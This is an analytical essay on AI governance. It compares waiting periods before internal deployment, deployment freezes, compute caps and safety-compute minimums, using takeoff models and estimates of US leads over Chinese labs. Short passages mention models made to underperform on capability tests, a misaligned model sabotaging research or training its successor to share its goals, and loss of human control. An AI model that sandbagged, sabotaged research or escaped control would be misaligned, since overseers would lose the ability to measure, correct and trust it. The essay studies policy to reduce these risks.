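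A deployment freeze restricts which models may do AI research by their capability instead of their age. The developer or a regulator sets a capability level, and no model above it may do AI research. Unlike in the freeze that a developer might adopt as part of a pause, experiments continue and compute keeps growing, but the models doing the research stop improving.

### From 14 days to 90

One of the five principles of the legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 is speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and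 that successor might build the next. Amodei wants the law to draw a line between the two. He suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The promise doesn't cover safety research.

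The effect of a waiting period depends on which models it covers and when the wait starts. If it covers only models that are significantly better than their predecessors, a company could make many small improvements and never wait. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model during training, and file each one's hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after filing, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. A family of models is covered once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements add up.

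Under this proposal, the developer can keep training a model during the waiting period. Blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and unused algorithms would pile up. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency, such as another model already causing damage. annawang expects that the waiting period will need to get longer over time because some problems in more capable models are hard to find in a few days, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

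A simpler rule would allow companies to do internal research only with models they have released to the public. Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that this would let the public see what is driving an intelligence explosion. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index. The length of the wait would depend on how quickly a company released its models. Brinton doesn't think the rule would be enough on its own to pace AI development.

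### Why an older model slows research

During a waiting period, people and the best permitted model keep designing and running experiments, so the developer loses only the extra progress the new model would have added. But this loss recurs in every generation, because by the time one model has finished its wait, the developer has trained a better one that it can't use yet.

A waiting period slows research more when models are improving faster. As a first approximation, suppose that all growth in research productivity comes from better AI and that the wait is two months. If productivity doubles every four months, the permitted model is half a doubling behind the new one and 71% (1/√2) as productive, so the wait cuts the pace of research by 29%. If productivity doubles every month, the permitted model is two doublings behind, and the wait cuts the pace by 75%.

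This overstates the loss, because slower progress also narrows the gap between the newest model and the one permitted to do research. Suppose productivity would double every month at full speed, but a two-month wait halves the pace. Productivity then doubles every two months, so the permitted model is one doubling behind and half as productive. Half the productivity produces half the pace, as assumed, so the cut settles at 50% rather than 75%.

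The table extends this calculation and compares the waiting period with halving research compute. It assumes a fixed stock of chips and a compute elasticity of one half.

| Full-speed doubling time of research productivity | Cut in pace, first approximation | Cut in pace once progress has slowed | Time a two-month wait adds to each doubling | Time that halving research compute adds to each doubling |
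|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 29% | 23% | 1.2 months | 1.7 months |
| 1 month | 75% | 50% | 1.0 month | 0.4 months |
| Half a month | 94% | 64% | 0.9 months | 0.2 months |

A two-month wait adds about a month to each doubling whether takeoff is slow or fast, but halving research compute gains very little time when doublings are short. A developer who doesn't know how fast takeoff will be can therefore predict the time gained from a wait much better than the time gained from a constant cut in compute.

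Lifland and colleagues see a political advantage in the rule having its largest effect when takeoff is fast and therefore more dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept the rule because, if they are right, it will have little effect.

A waiting period has less effect while people still do much of the research, since it doesn't make them less productive. It also has less effect if, as Tadepalli argues, AI labour accounts for less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

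### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project tested both of Amodei's waiting periods in its takeoff model. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by a median of about 2 months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff, would delay SAR by about 2 weeks and TED-AI by about 4 weeks.

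In the runs with the longer wait, the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. A law is unlikely to be in force within weeks, and Amodei's wording would exempt small improvements. The medians also come from wide distributions.

The waiting periods delay TED-AI more than SAR, as one would expect if the rule matters more once AI does all the research. Judging by the medians, the 60-to-90-day wait lengthens the time between the two milestones by roughly 1.5 to 3 months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. But subtracting one median delay from the other does not necessarily give the median increase, because the simulated run with the middle delay to SAR may not be the one with the middle delay to TED-AI. The modellers would have to measure the interval within each run to find out how much it grows.

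Gould and Bostock ran the same model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. These results are close to Lifland's, though for a later milestone. They don't independently confirm Lifland's figures, because any error in how the model represents AI's contribution to research would affect both.

In Gould and Bostock's runs, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by only 2.1, presumably because a longer wait slows progress more and so narrows the gap between models. At the lower rate, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably more, since the return falls as the wait gets longer. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September.

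Lifland would make the waiting period longer than 90 days. In July, Lifland and colleagues suggested that for AI research, companies should use only models trained at least nine months earlier. They also considered a deployment freeze, but thought a single country could keep it in place permanently only if the permitted capability level was fairly high. A freeze also requires a regulator to measure capability, and companies might deliberately make their models underperform on the tests. A regulator could more easily establish when a model finished training.

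### Waits, freezes and caps compared

Gan's takeoff model gives a rough estimate of how much time longer waits and freezes would gain, although Gan doesn't report these calculations. Under a waiting period, the pace of research depends on the model the lab had some months earlier, so calculating the dates requires going through takeoff step by step instead of using a research clock alone. The settings are the same as before. Each rule starts at the Automated Coder (AC), and the waiting periods apply to every improvement after that. The cap reduces the research share from 64% to 15%.

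| Rule | Delay halfway from AC to TED-AI | Delay to TED-AI | Time added to the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 0.4 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
| Two-month wait | 1.4 months | 2.6 months | 1.2 months |
| Nine-month wait | 4.1 months | 7.3 months | 3.1 months |
| Deployment freeze at AC | 5.8 months | 12.1 months | 6.3 months |
| 15% cap | 8.3 months | 9.1 months | 0.7 months |
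| 15% cap and two-month wait | 9.7 months | 11.6 months | 1.9 months |

The last column is the time each rule adds to the controllable period if AI becomes useful for alignment at the halfway point. A two-month wait delays TED-AI by less than a third as long as the cap does, but adds more time to the second half of that period. A nine-month wait adds more than four times as much time to that half as the cap. Lifland and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own model: progress is faster at low capability levels and slower at high ones under a waiting period than under minimum allocations of compute to customers and safety work.

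If AI is already useful for alignment at AC, the whole delay counts, and the cap gains more time than any of the waits in the table. In either case, the freeze gains more time than any other single rule, because the AI researchers never get better than they were at AC. TED-AI still arrives after 30 months, since the lab's growing supply of chips eventually makes up for its weaker researchers.

These delays are shorter than those the AI Futures Project estimates for similar waiting periods. One likely reason is that better AI speeds up research only tenfold in Gan's settings. If better AI sped up research more, having to use an older model would slow research more.

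In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean judge caps to be "similarly good or slightly better" compared with waiting periods, but say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would rather combine a cap with a waiting period or freeze. In Gan's model, combining a cap with a two-month wait gives a delay almost equal to the sum of their separate delays. Lifland and Dean think the choice between the two policies is close enough that if one turns out to be much more feasible, people should push for that one.

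Their comparison is partly a response to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather block internal deployment (a company's use of a model in its own work) than move compute away from capability research. Hubinger mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessment, in which the developer would have to show that a model was safe enough before using it internally. Unlike a fixed waiting period, which would end on schedule even if tests had gone badly, this kind of block could last as long as the problem did.

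The drawback is that someone has to judge the risk. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block internal use, but expects that the current state of risk assessment makes contested decisions unavoidable. A fixed wait makes it harder for a company to argue for an exemption, or for a government to treat one company worse than another. A law could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and letting the agency extend it when tests find a problem, much as Amodei suggests.

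A capable but misaligned model might sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own goals. Lifland and colleagues point out that keeping the newest models out of research delays when any model could do this. Whichever way the block ends, it has this advantage over a cap, because under a cap the newest model can start work on its successor at once, only with less compute.

### Checking that a developer waits

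Unlike a cap, a waiting period can be enforced without adding up chip-hours. But in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland argues that to verify almost any restriction on AI research, including a delay to internal deployment, auditors need to know how a company uses its compute. Otherwise, the company could run the new model on unmonitored chips.

The disclosure system that Larsen and Dean propose would help enforce waiting periods, because the company's logs would also contain a record of which model ran in each internal job and which research jobs that model launched. An auditor could then search the logs for new models that had contributed to capability research before their waiting period ended.

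The auditor would still have to decide what counts as helping. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn this with some practice. They would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Alternatively, new models could be allowed to do safety research only on a reserved portion of compute. The company would have to publish the results, so it would gain little by disguising capability work as safety research.

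If a company releases a model while still barred from using it for internal research, a competitor can use that model for AI research immediately. Lifland and Dean distinguish internal lags from "uniform" ones, which also cover external use and would prevent this. But under a uniform lag, the public would get new models later and could no longer see them before they start to change AI research.

### The criticism of 14 days

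Häggström thinks Anthropic's experiment is far too small. Suppose Anthropic is six generations away from a model it can no longer stop from taking over the world. If all progress stopped for 14 days in each generation, and no unused ideas piled up in the meantime, the company would gain 84 days. Häggström had compared Amodei's September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, Häggström thinks the comparison should have been to slowing from 90 to 85.

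The takeoff models predict even shorter delays than Häggström's estimate of 84 days. Lifland's median delay to TED-AI is about four weeks, a third as long, and Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence is 37 days, less than half as long. Much of the difference arises because research continues with older models during each wait.

Lifland still calls the 14 days non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique. If Anthropic keeps the rule throughout takeoff, it should gain far more time than the 2 to 3 days from its six-week training delay. An experiment could also show whether staff can keep a new model out of capability research, which a company would need to know before trying a longer wait.

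Häggström also criticizes Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. But on Lifland's figures, a developer that waited 60 to 90 days on its own could lose its whole lead over other US companies before it reached TED-AI.

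## Moving compute and automated researchers to safety work

A developer can do more safety work and keep its whole lead by giving safety research chips that were serving customers, because every capability still arrives on its full-speed date. Taking the same chips from capability research adds just as much safety work but also delays later capabilities. A cap or waiting period on its own gives safety research more time by delaying capabilities, but the research goes no faster unless the developer also gives it more compute or researchers.

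Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes how labs divide their compute as one of three measures that would let the public follow what they are doing.

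### Automated researchers as copies

A takeoff model can represent automated researchers as copies of an AI running on chips. The number of copies is the compute available for running them divided by the compute each one needs, and their output also depends on how fast and how well each copy works. A developer moves automated researchers to safety work by giving the copies safety tasks, which also moves the compute they run on to safety work.

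Research also needs chips for experiments. Gan combines these with the chips that run AI researchers in a single term for research compute, so losing 6% of the total has the same effect whichever kind is lost. Suppose AI does all of a lab's research and the copies run on 12% of its research compute. EconoTimes gives that share for AI-driven research at Anthropic in the same week, though it may include some experiments. If half of the copies move to safety work, capability research loses 6% of its compute, and with an elasticity of one half its pace falls by only 3%. Greenblatt's model separates labour from experiment compute and gives labour an exponent of 0.55, which implies that halving the labour would slow capability research by 32%.

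A combined term may also overstate or understate the benefit to safety research. In Gan's settings, doubling the compute for safety research speeds up learning by about a fifth, no matter how the lab uses the extra chips. The gain could be much larger if safety research has plenty of chips for experiments but too few researchers. It could be smaller if AI learns to do safety research much later than capability research, as Carlsmith fears. Larsen and Dean propose logs that would list research jobs separately from internal inference (running models for the company's own use). Auditors could use these logs to estimate how much compute goes to experiments and how much to automated researchers.

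### Safety knowledge and risk

In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, N, that makes this less likely:

dN/dt = σ × y(s)

The yield, σ, is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds when it gets its usual 5% of the lab's compute. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this for the share s that safety research actually gets:

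y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

The first half represents the learning that continues without dedicated compute. The second half has diminishing returns, so even giving all of the lab's compute to safety research makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

Knowledge then lowers the risk at every later date:

risk rate = [h(F) + g(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−N)

F is capability and dF/dt is the pace of progress. A model in use keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions, which creates a state risk of h(F) per month. The lab also takes on a step risk of g(F) per unit of capability gained, because it is training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Adding 0.69 to N halves both kinds of risk from then on.

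The risk rates over the whole takeoff add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.39, and halving H reduces the probability to 50%.

Gan takes the 75% from an example Lifland and colleagues used to illustrate how a limit on risk might work. Gan assumes that half of the full-speed risk is state risk. Three quarters of the total comes in the second half of the capability range, which the full-speed lab crosses in its last three months. One more month at the final risk rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

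The yield comes from the same example. Lifland and colleagues supposed that outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would limit it, reducing the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats this as equivalent to a 12-month freeze at the Automated Coder (AC), with safety research keeping its usual 5% of compute. For such a freeze to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later risk.

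### When a slowdown lowers risk

Suppose a lab takes 20 months instead of 10 to cross a given range of capability. The state risk doubles and the step risk stays the same, so if the lab learned nothing in the extra ten months, its total risk would rise. At Gan's yield, safety research in those months reduces all later risk by 58%.

A month's pause is therefore worth taking if

knowledge gained in the month × risk still ahead > state risk during the month

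At AC, the left side is 0.119 and the right side is 0.002. Later in takeoff, the current model is more dangerous and less future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. In Gan's scenario, a short freeze stops being worthwhile at month 15.9 of the 18 if safety research keeps its usual share, and at month 16.7 if it also gets the freed compute.

The table applies Gan's equations to a 12-month freeze at AC with different yields. The full-speed risk is 75% in every row. Gan reports the 40% and 15% in the second row, and the other figures come from a separate calculation.

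| Yield of safety research | Risk if all compute serves customers during the freeze | Risk if safety research keeps its usual 5% | Risk if safety research also gets the freed research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice Gan's | 40% | 17% | 2% |
| Gan's | 57% | 40% | 15% |
| Half of Gan's | 67% | 57% | 38% |
| A quarter of Gan's | 71% | 67% | 56% |
| None | 76% | 76% | 76% |

At Gan's yield, the same 12 months leave a risk of 15% to 57%, depending on how the lab uses its compute. With no yield, the freeze increases the risk, but only slightly, because a model at AC is not yet very dangerous.

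Adding time late in takeoff is riskier than moving compute to safety research. Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while a 21-month waiting period would raise it by 17 points because it adds time when models are most dangerous. Gan also compares such rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research reduces the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of a waiting period ranges from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Waiting late in takeoff works best when stronger models make safety research more productive, or when the danger continues after takeoff.

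Gan finds that if a lab pauses at AC for 12 months while its stock of chips grows, the risk falls by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything during the pause, because the lab restarts with more chips and spends less time at the dangerous levels. But this result assumes that step risk rises only in proportion to pace. If doubling the pace more than doubles step risk, the faster progress after the restart could make the pause harmful, which is the concern about an overhang.

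### Customers or capability research

Gan asks how much risk a lab could remove if customers gave up a fixed 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive during takeoff, or about two months' worth. If the lab takes compute only from customers and keeps the shares constant, it can raise safety research from 5% to 14.8% of compute. This reduces the risk from 75% to 58% without delaying any capabilities.

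The same sacrifice achieves more if the lab does most of the extra safety work early. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of compute, and its share falls in steps until it is back to 5% halfway from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). This lowers the risk to 51%, again with no delay. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of takeoff, and customers lose less because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. A simpler schedule, which gives safety research about 26% of compute for roughly the first year and 5% after that, leaves a risk of 52%.

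Gan's risk equation implies that a lab keeping safety research at its usual share would need to freeze at AC for about eight months to cut risk from 75% to 51%. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a lab can get the same benefit without slowing down. These percentages depend heavily on the starting risk. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the best schedule lowers it to 14%.

Moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays TED-AI by 0.11 months, or about three days, and each further point adds a slightly longer delay. This gives all safety research more time before each capability arrives. Starting from the constant shares above, a point taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than a point taken from customers.

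The delay also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the compute that capability research frees up when the lab reaches TED-AI. If customers could then use nearly all of the lab's compute, they would lose a lot from the delay, and they would lose less if the lab took the compute for safety work directly from them. If they could use only the 45% they have at full speed, they would lose less if the lab took it from capability research. They would lose the same amount either way if they could use 63.5%.

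Other assumptions can settle which source to take compute from, regardless of what happens after TED-AI. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute, or the compute elasticity is below 0.31, each percentage point of compute taken from capability research causes so little delay that it is always the better source. The available estimates fall on both sides of 64%. Gan cites about three quarters for OpenAI in 2024 and half in 2025, and about 60% for Anthropic in 2025. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, the opposite tends to hold, because the time gained by slowing down achieves less.

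If customers give up only 11.5% of services, letting the lab cut capability research as well improves the best result by less than a percentage point. It matters more when customers give up more. If they lose 69% of services, taking compute only from them leaves a risk of 30%. Cutting capability research as well reduces the risk to 21%, with a delay of under three months, even if customers can use all the freed compute after TED-AI.

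### A 25% minimum for safety research

Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government could require companies to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. At least 70% would go to serving customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies could also donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits.

Companies would have little to gain from disguising capability research as safety research if they had to publish it, so a regulator would not have to tell the two apart. Doing so would be very difficult because most projects are a mixture. Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it once the rule was producing useful safety work. However, companies may keep their best code and algorithms out of research they have to publish, which would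 make it less relevant to their most advanced models.

Some of the safety work would still improve capability. Lifland and colleagues assume that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capability as much as another 5% spent on capability research. On Gan's research clock, a lab that cut capability research from 50% to 5% of its compute at AC would delay TED-AI by 15.1 months. Including the extra 5% reduces the delay to 10.2 months.

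Westover and Sheffield think the boundary between safety and capability research is too fuzzy for any definition to track what improves capability. If their own definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider counting narrow safety work as capability research. This would make a cap easier to enforce, but safety research would have to compete for the capped compute.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) makes a lower-stakes proposal. Companies would promise to spend 25% of their compute on safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. This may show what an industry can afford, but not how much risk the same share would remove in AI. ptd calls the proposal obviously insufficient, since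 the AI Futures Model puts TED-AI at a score of about 210, but thinks that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

Gan's results support giving safety research a large share of compute at AC and a smaller share later. The lab would do better by shifting compute from customers to safety research as takeoff goes on only if the yield from that research rose more than threefold between AC and TED-AI.

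Such promises also depend on what counts as safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It later said that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes another large use of compute for safety. Monitoring can make today's models less dangerous, but it may add little lasting knowledge. If monitoring counted towards a 25% minimum, a company could meet most of the requirement without doing much more safety research.

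### Learning first, then replaying takeoff

Gan also studies a much more drastic plan called learn-then-replay. The plan must never let the risk rate exceed about 0.05 a month, shared among three companies. It also must not delay any capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

For the first 12 months, the lab stays at AC and gives all of its compute to safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and give the other 87.5% to safety research. The lab reaches TED-AI in month 30, 12 months later than on the full-speed path.

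After an ordinary 12-month stop at AC, the lab would use its extra chips to catch up, and TED-AI would arrive only 5.2 months late. Under learn-then-replay, the lab never uses them to catch up. But it would have to keep holding back for 18 months after it resumes, even though it would have enough spare compute to double its pace at any time.

At Gan's yield, the plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe. The lowest yield at which it satisfies both conditions is 69% of Gan's, where the risk is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, but they receive no service at all for the first 30 months. A company that depends on revenue could hardly survive that without outside support.

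A version with a smaller loss to customers shortens the learning phase to 7.5 months, then gives 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. Customers lose about half of the service value over the first two years, but 4.1% over five years. The risk is 8%, but this version stays within the risk limit only if the yield is at least as high as Gan assumes.

No plan can satisfy both conditions if the yield is too low. Without any safety knowledge, a model just short of TED-AI would have a state risk about 57 times the limit, so the lab has to halve the risk almost six times. At Gan's yield, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research, for a total of 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, so the yield must be at least 57% of Gan's. Learn-then-replay needs 69%, and Gan leaves open whether another plan could work at yields between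 57% and 69%.

### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan's 8.3% depends on one number in an illustrative example and on treating a system of risk limits as a 12-month freeze. Besides slowing companies down, the system that Lifland and colleagues had in mind would give them a reason to withdraw a model caught misbehaving, or to choose safer designs that cost more to run. If such measures account for part of the fall from 75% to 40%, safety research accounts for less of it than Gan assumes.

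The equation also assumes that every month of research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, however much researchers already know. Under this assumption, extending the freeze with extra safety compute from one year to two would reduce the risk from 15% to under 3%. In practice, the easier problems may run out, which Bostrom expects to happen some time after AGI arrives.

Knowledge may also become less useful as models change. If half of it no longer applies by TED-AI, Gan finds that a 12-month pause at AC, with the freed compute going to safety research, leaves a risk of about 31% instead of 15%. Learn-then-replay also becomes less effective, because it relies on a year of research on AC-level models to make much stronger ones safe. In a version of the scenario with only state risk, it would then need a higher yield than Gan's.

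Gan's basic scenario may be too pessimistic in that it leaves out most of what AI companies hope automated safety researchers will do. In the scenario, a model at TED-AI makes capability research ten times as fast as a model at AC does, but it doesn't speed up safety research at all. Eightfold growth in compute doesn't speed it up either, because learning depends only on the share of compute that safety research gets.

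Amodei is much more hopeful about this. In September, he argued for an extra year or two because researchers can learn so much from current models. In November, he added that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, and that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

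Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". That view is hard to reconcile with the result of under 3% after two years, even though Gan derived the yield from an example that Lifland helped to write.

A fourfold difference in yield would explain much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. At Gan's yield, a two-year freeze at AC with the freed compute moved to safety research makes the risk small, much as Amodei hopes. At a quarter of that yield, a two-year freeze leaves a 39% risk and a five-year freeze leaves 12%. The experiment in which Anthropic's models beat two human researchers on one safety problem is some evidence for a high yield, but nobody knows how much solving that problem lowers the risk of catastrophe.

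A regulator may not need to settle this before choosing how to divide the compute. Gan compares fixed divisions across ten versions of safety research, which differ in yield and in how fast knowledge loses its value. A single compromise division comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best choice in every version, as long as safety work doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the compromise can be several points worse, so measuring how much safety work speeds up capability may be more urgent than measuring its yield.

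The yield matters far more to a regulator who promises to keep the risk below a fixed limit. With the limit used for learn-then-replay, Gan calculates that a lab that slows down only as much as necessary would fall 12 months behind its full-speed dates at the assumed yield, 25 months behind at half that yield, and 52 months behind at a quarter of it.

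## Spending a lead over rivals

A lab that slows down while its rivals keep going uses up some of its lead. *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay series that urged the United States to stay ahead of China, valued a healthy lead partly because it gives democracies a margin of error during an intelligence explosion. It argued that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution.

### Months, capability and compute

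A lead in months is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. A lead in capability is the gap between the two developers' best models on some scale, and a lead in compute is the ratio of the leader's chips to the rival's. All three can stay the same for years when progress is steady, but they diverge when progress accelerates.

Suppose a rival follows the leader's path through takeoff exactly six months later, without copying anything. In Gan's settings, compute doubles every six months, so the rival always has half as many chips as the leader. The table is a separate calculation from those settings.

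| Leader's position | Rival's position | Lead in months | Leader's compute relative to the rival's | Capability gap, as a share of the distance from AC to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 0 (AC) | 6 | 2 times | 10% |
| Month 12 | Month 6 | 6 | 2 times | 20% |
| Month 18 (TED-AI) | Month 12 | 6 | 2 times | 71% |

The capability gap grows sevenfold while the other two leads stay the same. Conversely, a capability gap of 10% equals a lead of six months at the start of takeoff and about ten days at the end. A rival whose models score slightly lower on a benchmark could be half a year behind or almost level, depending on how fast AI is progressing.

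### The arithmetic of a lead

In the simplest case, the rival is six months behind and moves at a steady pace whatever the leader does. If the leader stops, the rival draws level after six months. If the leader runs at half pace, the rival draws level after 12 months, because the leader makes only six months of progress in that time while the rival makes 12. Either way, the leader ends up six months behind its full-speed schedule.

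More generally, a leader that is L months ahead and runs at a fraction p of its full pace loses its lead after L/(1 − p) months. At 90% of full pace, a six-month lead lasts five years. The leader can choose when to slow down, but the total delay before the rival catches up is always L months.

A leader that pauses early can regain some of its lead because its compute keeps growing. In the scenario above, a leader that pauses at AC for six months restarts level with its rival but with twice as many chips. It reaches TED-AI 2.4 months later than it would have without the pause, and the rival arrives 3.6 months after that. If the leader instead pauses for six months just before TED-AI, it arrives six months late and has no lead left. In either case, delaying TED-AI by more than six months would let the rival get there first.

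### A rival that copies

A rival that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives the rival, or follower, two sources of progress:

follower's pace = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower closes a share δ of the capability gap each month by copying the leader, which might involve published methods, stolen algorithms, or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). When the leader halts, the follower continues its own research but has less and less left to copy as the gap closes.

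If own research moves at a constant speed a and the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a

months. The ratio u compares copying with own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the lead was G/(a + δG) months, so

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 1 if the follower copies nothing and rises as copying becomes more important.

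Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of a 4 to 8 month lead and of about 12 months for the follower to catch up if the leader halted. Together they imply that copying accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. With a six-month lead, the leader could stop for about 12 months, rather than six, before the follower caught up.

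The leader gains even more time by slowing down than by halting. By the same equations, a follower six months behind moves its own research at only about a fifth of the leader's full pace. A leader at half pace would therefore never lose its lead, though the time it could halt without losing it would fall from 12 months towards 6.8.

Gan also simulates a follower during an accelerating takeoff. The leader stays ahead until TED-AI if it puts at least 0.85% of its compute into capability research. At that share, takeoff lasts 46.9 months instead of 18, so a six-month lead allows a delay of almost 29 months. If the leader uses only 0.5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

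These gains depend on how much the follower copies, and Gan inferred that share instead of measuring it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own compute, talent and data, from those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of US models. Only the derived part slows when American companies slow down. Lifland and colleagues count this as a benefit of domestic pacing, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

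Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Distillation probably reduces the compute a lab needs several-fold, though distilled models may do worse outside the benchmarks they were tuned for. Copying other labs' methods helps less, because leading labs copy too and a new training run takes perhaps three months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. That makes a share as high as 94% hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out 58%.

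### How large is the lead?

The AI Futures Project's estimate of 4 to 8 months is close to other recent estimates. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hold Chinese labs back. Anthropic has suggested that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acted against distillation and evasion of export controls.

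All the estimates of today's lead are too short to allow Amodei's "extra year or two" against a rival that copies nothing. If the rival copies as much as Gan infers, a halt could last about a year, the lower end of what Amodei wants.

A developer can also lengthen the catch-up time before spending it. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of copying, which represents better security for algorithms, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which represents restrictions on hardware, raises it to 13.5. The model does not include the costs of either policy.

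### The compute argument

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' real advantage is its multiyear lead in compute, not its few-month lead in research, and puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) gave the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1.

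No single US company has all of that compute. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That matches a compute elasticity of one half, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. If compute doubles every six months, a 3.5-fold advantage equals 11 months of growth and a ninefold advantage equals 19 months.

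On this argument, a US lab could use up its months-long lead without falling behind. Once the two labs were level, it could match the Chinese lab's research speed with 29% of the compute it now uses for research, and use the rest for safety and security. Or it could use twice as much research compute as the Chinese lab and slowly rebuild its lead.

By the same figures, if both labs start with 64% of their compute in capability research, as in Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, a cap of about 18% would slow the US lab to the Chinese lab's speed at equal capability. Under the 15% cap they propose, the US lab would be about 10% slower than the Chinese lab. It might well be able to tolerate that temporarily, because it would start with a lead of some months and the Chinese lab would have less to copy. But the cap would use up some of that lead, and the US lab's compute would no longer protect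 it.

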